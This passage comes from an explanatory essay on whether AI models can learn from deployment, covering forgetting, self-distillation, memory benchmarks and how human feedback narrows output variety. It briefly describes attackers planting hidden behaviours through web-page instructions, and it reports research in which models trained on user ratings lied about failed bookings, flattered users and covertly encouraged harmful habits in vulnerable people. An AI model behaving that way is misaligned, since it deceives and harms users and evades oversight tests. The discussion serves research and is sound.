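Robotics companies are starting to offer customers something similar. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from Weave, a partner that makes laundry-folding robots, to its pretraining cut missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times a person had to step in. Some of that data may be demonstrations that people recorded for training, and learning from those would not be learning from deployment. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside companies upload their own data and tune its models for their robots.

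Cursor has advantages the maker of a general chatbot lacks. Its users all do similar work, they react within minutes or hours, and a test suite can catch many kinds of damage before a new version goes out. A general model serves people who want very different things, and some of them are hostile. The blogger Sean Goedecke gives the risk of attack as one reason why continuous learning isn't yet a product. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page today has to hope that an AI with useful permissions reads it. If models learned from what they read, the attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in the weights of many of them and wait until one gained access to something valuable, such as a means of payment.

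## Whether a model can keep what it learns in use

Even if every user were honest, a developer who wanted a model to learn from its work would face two difficulties. The developer can train very little into the model's weights from a single session, and training on new material can erase what the model learned earlier.

### How little one session teaches

Suppose a model attempts a task and finds out only whether it succeeded. If the chance of success is p, information theory limits what the result can teach it, on average, to

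H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Learning only whether an attempt succeeded gives the model at most one bit of information on average. It gives much less on a task the model nearly always fails, because another failure is almost certain. If someone shows the model the right answer instead, it can learn up to −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model would have produced that answer. This amount is largest for the least probable answers.

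| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

At a 1% success rate, a model needs at least 12 attempts on average to gain one bit, and each attempt can be very long. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. In pretraining, a model predicts text and gets feedback on every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. At that rate, 200,000 tokens of text offer about 600,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length offers at most one. This comparison somewhat overstates pretraining's advantage, because many of its bits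 concern wording rather than whether the work succeeded, which is what the single bit from an attempt measures.

A person clearly learns far more from one episode than its outcome, though how much more is hard to measure. A lawyer who loses a case learns one fact from the verdict, but she also saw which witness the jury distrusted and which argument the judge kept interrupting, and she can often work out why she lost.

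A model can do some of this while the session lasts, because the transcript contains similar clues and models are good at using their context. Getting the lesson into the weights is much harder. Cursor needs large batches because its rewards are noisy, and a single customer's sessions would probably be far too few to train on.

### Why a model can't simply remember everything

The bet on training before release relies on long contexts to hold what a model learns on the job. Patel objects partly because of the memory this takes. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, which stores 320 KB for every token in its context. Its 70 billion weights take up 16 bits each and it trained on 15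 trillion tokens, so the weights take up only 0.075 bits on average per token of training data. The model therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage for each token in its context as for each token it trained on.

| | One token | A million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | 320 KB | 320 GB |
| In the weights | 0.075 bits | About 9 KB |

A million-token context would need more than twice as much memory as the model, which takes up 140 GB. The six months of work discussed earlier came to about 26 million tokens, which would need more than 8,000 GB for a single user.

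These figures measure storage rather than knowledge. A million tokens of plain text fit in a file of a few megabytes, and the other 320 GB is needed to keep the text ready for use. Developers can reduce that storage, and newer models store less per token. Patel mentions methods that attend to only part of the context or compress it, and he doesn't think model design is the fundamental bottleneck.

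He also argues that compression is useful in itself. People get better at their jobs by keeping a few insights rather than recalling every day in perfect detail, and he notes that some people with extraordinary recall of random numbers struggle with abstractions. This is only an analogy, and a model could in principle have both a detailed record and general lessons.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he uses a saxophone analogy to illustrate skills that text can't carry. He says that even notes from infinitely many beginners wouldn't let the next beginner play well on the first try. That is surely true of the saxophone, but a model starting a new job has already read and practised a great deal. It is more like a trained saxophonist joining a new band, who benefits a lot from notes.

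The experiments described earlier support each side for different kinds of learning. Training on the lessons helped more than keeping them in the context in the grid games, but for summaries, a written description of a user's taste worked about as well as training. Notes seem to be enough for preferences and facts, but less adequate for skills that take practice.

### How new learning damages old

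A network uses the same weights for many tasks. When training adjusts them to reduce errors on a new task, the new examples don't show how the change affects earlier tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the resulting loss of earlier learning, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two, and it lost the ability to add one as it learned to add two.

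Developers can partly prevent forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or freezing the model and training an adapter. The first two methods are harder to use on a general model than on a small network, because a general model has too many abilities for anyone to list them all, let alone keep examples of each.

A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues described this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. In an early version of the work, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a network with no hidden layers. Over time, many of the network's units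 stopped responding to any input, its weights grew large, and the remaining units became too alike.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, estimates how much each unit contributes to the network's output and periodically replaces a tiny share of the least useful ones. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so adding it doesn't disturb the output. Networks trained this way kept learning throughout the tests. But they were small image classifiers and controllers for simulated robots, and replacing units doesn't protect what a network already knows.

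### Why learning by reward forgets less

Some kinds of training cause much less forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught small models new tasks using either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards success. The tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions, calling software tools and, for a robot model, picking up a can. The team trained dozens of versions with different settings so that it could compare models that had learned the new task equally well, then tested them on unrelated abilities. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost more of theirs as they got better at the new task.

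The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum covers every possible answer y. It is zero if the distributions are identical.

Suppose a model gives a question's two right answers, A and B, probabilities of 60% and 10%, and gives a wrong answer, C, the remaining 30%. In an idealised case, training by reward removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B the same, so their probabilities rise to about 86% and 14%. Training the model to imitate an expert who always writes B raises B from 10% to 100%. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, after training by reward and ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, after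 imitation.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal studied this more closely with a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so the network could answer correctly in many ways. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, the figure was 71%.

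They then worked out which set of correct labels would change the network least and trained another network to imitate them. It forgot even less than the network trained by reward. So reinforcement learning protects memory because the model learns from its own attempts (on-policy data), which it was already fairly likely to produce, and not because of the reward itself. A version that never used wrong answers also stayed close to the original model, although other researchers had credited the way reinforcement learning penalises wrong answers.

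Patel suggests another explanation, that reinforcement learning changes few of the weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested that idea among others and found that neither the number of changed weights nor the size of the changes consistently predicted forgetting. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands why movement on one task predicts losses on others.

If the law that forgetting grows with divergence holds more widely, learning creative strategies will probably make a model forget more, because adopting a strategy it almost never produces means moving far from its present behaviour.

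### Self-distillation

Reward training still learns at most one bit from a pass or fail. Self-distillation tries to keep its advantage in memory while extracting more from each example. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees only a question, x. The teacher also sees an expert's answer to that question, c. Training then goes as follows:

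1. The student writes its own answer, y.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer and, at each token, calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats with new questions.

The quantity that training reduces is

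L(θ) = KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)) = E[ln(π_θ(y | x) / π(y | x, c))],

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to its answer, π(y | x, c) is the probability that the teacher gives to the same answer, and E is the average over the student's answers. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 2%, training makes it less likely. The student therefore gets a correction at every token. In practice, the researchers got the best results with the two distributions in the opposite order.

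The method works only if seeing a good example improves the teacher. In a test of tool use, a model with 7 billion weights chose the right call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with an expert's answer in view. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid, so the teacher wasn't just copying the answer. It also stayed fairly close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model was 0.68, against 1.26 for a model trained by imitation.

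They then taught one model to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one skill at a time. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, but with ordinary imitation its performance on each skill fell as soon as it started on the next.

This is the most encouraging result on forgetting, but it covers a sequence of only three skills. An agent updated every five hours, as Cursor's can be, would go through more than 1,700 updates in a year. Dohare and colleagues saw their largest losses only after a very long series of tasks. Because the lessons come from expert answers, the experiment shows how a model can absorb what people know but provides little evidence about whether it can surpass them.

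Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same method but show the teacher the user's next message instead of an expert's answer. They report that an irrelevant message has little effect on training, presumably because it barely changes what the teacher would have written. This matters because people often change the subject in real conversations.

According to Patel, if the student makes a mistake early in a long task, the teacher's comments on later steps are still of little use, because those steps all follow from the mistake. One proposed fix is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards. A more basic limit is that the teacher can pass on only what it has learned from its context.

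Patel's more speculative remedy, which he calls dreaming, is for a model to practise in its own simulation of its work. He cites EfficientZero, an AI that learned Atari games by playing dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. He thinks EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours with an unfamiliar game. An office would be far harder to simulate than an Atari game, and practice in an inaccurate simulation could teach the model the wrong habits.

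### Parts that learn at different speeds

A developer can also change the network instead of the training method. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google note that a standard language model adapts to its context immediately but never changes its weights in use. Their design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at rates between these two extremes, some often and others rarely, so that new information can first be stored in the fast blocks and later influence the slow ones.

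In one test, they modified a version of Llama 3 in this way and gave it material on two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model largely lost the first language after it was given the second. With three levels of blocks, the modified model did almost as well as if it had been given only one language. The idea fits the problem well, but a test with two languages is even shorter than one with three skills. The main benchmarks of continual learning in 2026 didn't include Hope or any other method that changes weights.

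### Do systems with memory improve?

Those benchmarks test the simpler approach of leaving the weights unchanged and saving information elsewhere. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six series of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by working through the tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

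A strong model might do well on such tasks without learning anything. The benchmark therefore runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every question. The normalised gain is

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without).

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The table shows the results for two of the models tested.

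| Model | How it keeps experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full record in its context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long sessions | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes it writes for itself | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which saves facts and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full record in its context | 20.1% | $18 |
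| GPT-5.4 | Codex, which summarises long sessions | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which keeps a playbook | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes it writes for itself | 7.8% | $14 |

Each of the 12 systems in the study did better with its experience than the same model did without it. But none of the dedicated memory systems did better than plain context, which keeps the full record, and most did worse. Mem0 tied with plain context, and many of the margins of error are between 3 and 9 percentage points, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory is slightly too strong. Some figures on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, differ from those in the paper, and there Mem0 is a little ahead of plain context for GPT-5.4.

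The gains came mostly from a few kinds of task. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible improvement in forecasting furniture sales and 44% in the database task. The best system overall learned little about an opponent's habits in poker or the layout of a codebase. Every system failed to learn a pattern in a series of medical studies that experts had judged learnable, and seemed misled by coincidences in the data. Agents also tended to keep wrong early conclusions even when feedback contradicted them.

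Snorkel AI was still working on a human baseline in late November 2026, so it is unclear how low a gain of 25% is. The leaderboard had no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best current models may do better.

Other tests support the finding that memory usually helps. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models in two agent programs, and every form of memory beat having none. But agent programs often have a simple built-in memory, and adding a separate memory system to that made results worse in 11 of 50 cases.

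Memory can also make an agent perform worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a series of repairs of several recurring types. When the agent kept all its lessons in one shared memory, its average score was 0.008 lower than that of an agent that never updated its memory. When it stored and looked up the lessons separately for each type of repair, its score was 0.055 higher. In the shared memory, an instruction that helped with one kind of fault had interfered with the repair of others. Saved notes can interfere with one another much as changes to weights do, although notes are far easier to separate.

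Memory helps much more when later tasks resemble earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of task series in coding, research and reasoning. The first kind was designed so that agents could reuse solutions or evidence from earlier tasks in later ones. The second kind didn't guarantee this, and memory often brought little gain and sometimes made agents worse. In *ContinualSkillBench*, whose 500 subtasks build on one another, working through them in order generally helped, but the gain varied widely between models and subjects. An employee's later tasks usually build on earlier ones, so a series with reusable work is a reasonable model of many jobs.

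*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks for 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, with later levels drawing on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

Those scores don't isolate learning. An agent that passed each level it reached 76% of the time, without getting better or worse, would pass about 47% of all levels and finish about 25% of the tasks, almost exactly matching the actual results. On the same exam, feedback and a second try raised the typical system's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points. Agents can therefore correct some mistakes when someone points them out, but they may not apply those lessons to the next assignment.

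### Engineering problems and open questions

Several of these obstacles look like engineering problems. Contexts take up a lot of memory, but developers keep finding ways to reduce this. Giving each customer its own weights is expensive because computers run a model efficiently only when many requests share the same weights. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its hardware well, and that one person with a separate copy might pay over 100 times as much for the same work. A large company could supply enough requests, and adapters avoid most of the cost for everyone else. Interference between notes also seems manageable, since even simple sorting helped Cheng and colleagues' agent.

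Developers have partly solved the problem of forgetting. They can reduce it in small models over a few updates, but they have no theory of why the methods work, so they can't predict how much a large model will forget after thousands of updates. Updates may also change a model's behaviour in ways that tests of its old abilities miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. That change was harmless, but they also cite models that learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then misbehaved much more widely.

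The least understood problem is how to find the right lesson in a single experience. The lawyer can often tell which argument lost her case, but the agents on *Continual Learning Bench* often drew the wrong conclusion even when they had the whole record. Self-distillation can't fix this, because it would train the wrong conclusion into the weights.

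## Whether people's feedback makes AI more or less original

Even a model that retained everything it learned in use could become less original if it learned mainly from what people approve of. Researchers have mostly studied this by measuring variety, or how much a model's answers to the same request differ. Variety is easier to measure than originality, but a model can have either without the other. It could give everyone the same new proof, or tell ten different jokes that are all old. Variety still matters, because a model that always gives its most typical answer never produces an unusual one for training to reinforce.

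### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, for things such as slogans, stories and ideas. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. As in the test with ten nouns, they measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical answers score 1.

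When one model answered the same request multiple times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise phone cases, and most of the models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

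Comparing these figures with those for unrelated requests exaggerates the sameness, because any two answers to the same question share a subject. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a similarity of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

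They also ran the test on 15 models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the newer generation was no more varied on this measure. A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. The test had no answers from people for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the models were unusually repetitive or had learned a common human habit.

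Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 23 open models 390 requests in 13 languages. About three volunteers had already written answers to each request. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap in similarity between one model and a group of people.

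The fairest comparison is between answers from different models and answers from different people, because a person can't answer the same question 50 times without remembering earlier answers. The gap in this comparison is smaller, at 0.093, but it appeared in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, in which some of the smallest models wrote nonsense. None of the models was among the leaders of late 2026, for which the gap could be larger or smaller.

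### Why approval favours the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to take in, so a rater who compares two equally good jokes may lean towards the more typical one. Suppose the reward for an answer y is

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y),

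where u(y) is how good the answer really is and p(y) is the probability that the base model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α is the strength of the raters' bias.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving the trained model, π, away from the base model. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises the average of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/p(y)).

At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires the expression above to have the same value for every answer, which gives

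π(y) ∝ p(y) e^(r(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(u(y)/β).

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels out. Training therefore raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. Since 0.6³ is 0.216 and 0.4³ is 0.064, the split becomes about 77% to 23%. An answer that was 20 times less likely than the most likely answer becomes 8,000 times less likely. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of one third, except that the change is now built into the weights. A low temperature helped the small chess models by removing blunders, but that benefit doesn't apply to a choice among equally good poems.

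The formula also suggests a risk for systems that update often. If the penalty applies only to movement away from the previous version, each update adds another α/β, and after n updates the power is 1 + nα/β. If α/β is only 0.1, the power reaches 3 after 20 updates, which takes about four days for a system retrained every five hours. This extrapolation assumes that each update reaches the mathematical optimum, but real updates stop well short of it. The developers of Tab, Composer and Echo haven't reported whether their models' output became more uniform.

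Researchers have found the bias easier to measure. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of human ratings, choosing pairs that raters had judged equally correct. Raters still tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may be both more typical and more helpful, so some of this "bias" could be good judgement. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't infer from them what power applies to any real model.

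Automatic judges may add to the problem. Many developers train a reward model to predict human ratings and use its scores in place of people's. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. The scores from the reward models they tested matched people's ratings less closely when people had rated answers about equally. Training on such scores would favour one answer over others that people like just as much.

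### How much of the loss comes from feedback

Stages of training other than preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked variety in two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, through every stage. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

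| Stage | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Training on preferences between answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Models that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern of losses when another open model, Tulu 3, wrote poems. Its variety score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after training on examples to imitate, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

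Imitation therefore caused most of the loss in both families. The examples Olmo 3 Think imitated came from just two other AI models, and a GPT model judged some of the preferences used for Instruct. People's preference for the familiar can't explain losses that came from copying other models, so the mechanism *Verbalized Sampling* describes is probably one of several causes.

An AI judge preferred the fully trained Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although 16 attempts at a story produced the equivalent of only 2.6 different ones, down from 6.9. The models that skipped imitation and preference training kept their variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

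Some of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers, each with a probability, instead of one. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", one model kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With the new request, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a disc jockey who collapsed mid-song. In creative writing, the method raised variety by 1.6 to 2.1 times. Tulu kept 66.8% of its base model's variety with this method, compared with 23.8% with an ordinary request.

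Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary requests scored 1.83, a request for five jokes 2.93, and a request for five jokes with probabilities 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities to a request for a full list didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. Schaeffer and colleagues instead told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. All these requests bring back the range of the base model, which learned it from human writing.

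### When approval rewards flattery

In April 2025, user ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation for the flattery. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to its memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the new reward, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery the ratings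 caused.

None of the tests before release measured flattery. The update did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users liked it in an A/B test. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April the fault was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the A/B results were good.

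Flattery is a separate problem from sameness, but it also makes AI less original. Wolf wants a model that can contradict what researchers all believe. Rewarding a model for agreeing with people would train it to affirm those beliefs instead.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced worse behaviour by training small models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, some users gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

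This made the behaviour hard to catch, and common tests for flattery and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. Mixing in safety training helped little. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The vulnerable users in the experiment were easy to identify because their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows that a model can learn this behaviour from ratings, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen with real users.

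*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later looked for the same incentive in real use. Of the 1.5 million Claude conversations it analysed, fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. A reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage such responses. So users sometimes give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, and it is unknown what a model would learn from them.

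### Rewarding variety directly

A developer can also put variety into the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a method called DARLING. The model writes several answers to each request, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. The reward for an answer is

reward = quality × (share of the other answers that differ from it),

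with the second factor rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a model writes four jokes about programming and two of them use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its share is 2/3. The other two jokes each have a share of 1. Multiplying the factors means that a bad joke earns little however unusual it is.

The table compares DARLING with training on quality alone. The creative-writing rating works like a chess rating and is based on comparisons judged by another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

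| Model and training | Average number of different answers | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 5.28 | 636 |
| Llama 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 659 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| Llama 70B, before | 2.95 | 737 |
| Llama 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 1,261 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 1,531 |

Rewarding quality alone reduced variety, as the sceptics would expect. Rewarding quality and variety together increased variety and also led to better-rated writing than rewarding quality alone. Li and colleagues think this is because the model explored more during training. DARLING also beat ordinary reward training in competition mathematics, both on a single attempt and over many attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in their models therefore results partly from what developers choose to reward.

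*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rewards a group of stories for covering different genres, styles and tones and for not reusing names. A story can earn this reward only if it meets a minimum standard of quality, so the model isn't rewarded for varied nonsense. In two small models, measures of variety averaged more than 9% higher than with other methods, and quality held up. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents, so that preference training retains several successful ways of doing a task.

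These methods show that training by reward doesn't have to make a model repetitive. They are much weaker evidence about originality, because they compare a model's answers only with each other, not with what people have already written. A model could earn a high reward for a detective story, a ghost story and a love story that were all clichés. People also chose the list of genres, so a story that started a new genre would have to be labelled as an existing one. In Boden's terms, the training encourages wider exploration of known spaces.

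### Whether different experience makes models differ

Patel expects learning from deployment to increase variety in another way, by making AIs less like one another. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he says there are fewer than five prominent "AI minds", all similar because they trained on roughly the same data. He argues that they could become very different if each learned from its own work. An AI that spent a year in hospitals would bring different habits and knowledge to a question than one that spent the year in shipyards.

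He offers no measurements for this conjecture, and the nearest evidence is indirect. In the study by Davey and colleagues, switching to a different model gave more variety than asking the same one again, but those models differed in design and size as well as in training data. The simulated reader who wanted short, casual summaries changed a model's style within 50 exchanges, which suggests that copies serving different people would soon become different from one another. Each copy might also become more uniform as it settled on what its own user liked. Each user would then see less variety, even though there was more across all the copies.

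A direct test would be fairly cheap. A developer could train copies of one model on different organisations' records, ask them all the same open-ended questions, and check whether their answers varied more than those of copies without that training. Judges who didn't know which copy wrote each answer would have to confirm that the answers were still good.

The outcome would also depend on the reward. If hospitals and shipyards both rated answers by how familiar they seemed, their copies of the AI would learn different facts but could still settle into the same style. Rewarding results would let the copies diverge more, because a method that heals patients may have nothing in common with one that prevents rust.

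Two of Patel's other predictions count against this one. He expects the best model to attract the most users and therefore to improve fastest, which could leave fewer models in wide use. He also expects developers to merge what separate copies learn into one model, which would remove many of the differences between those copies.
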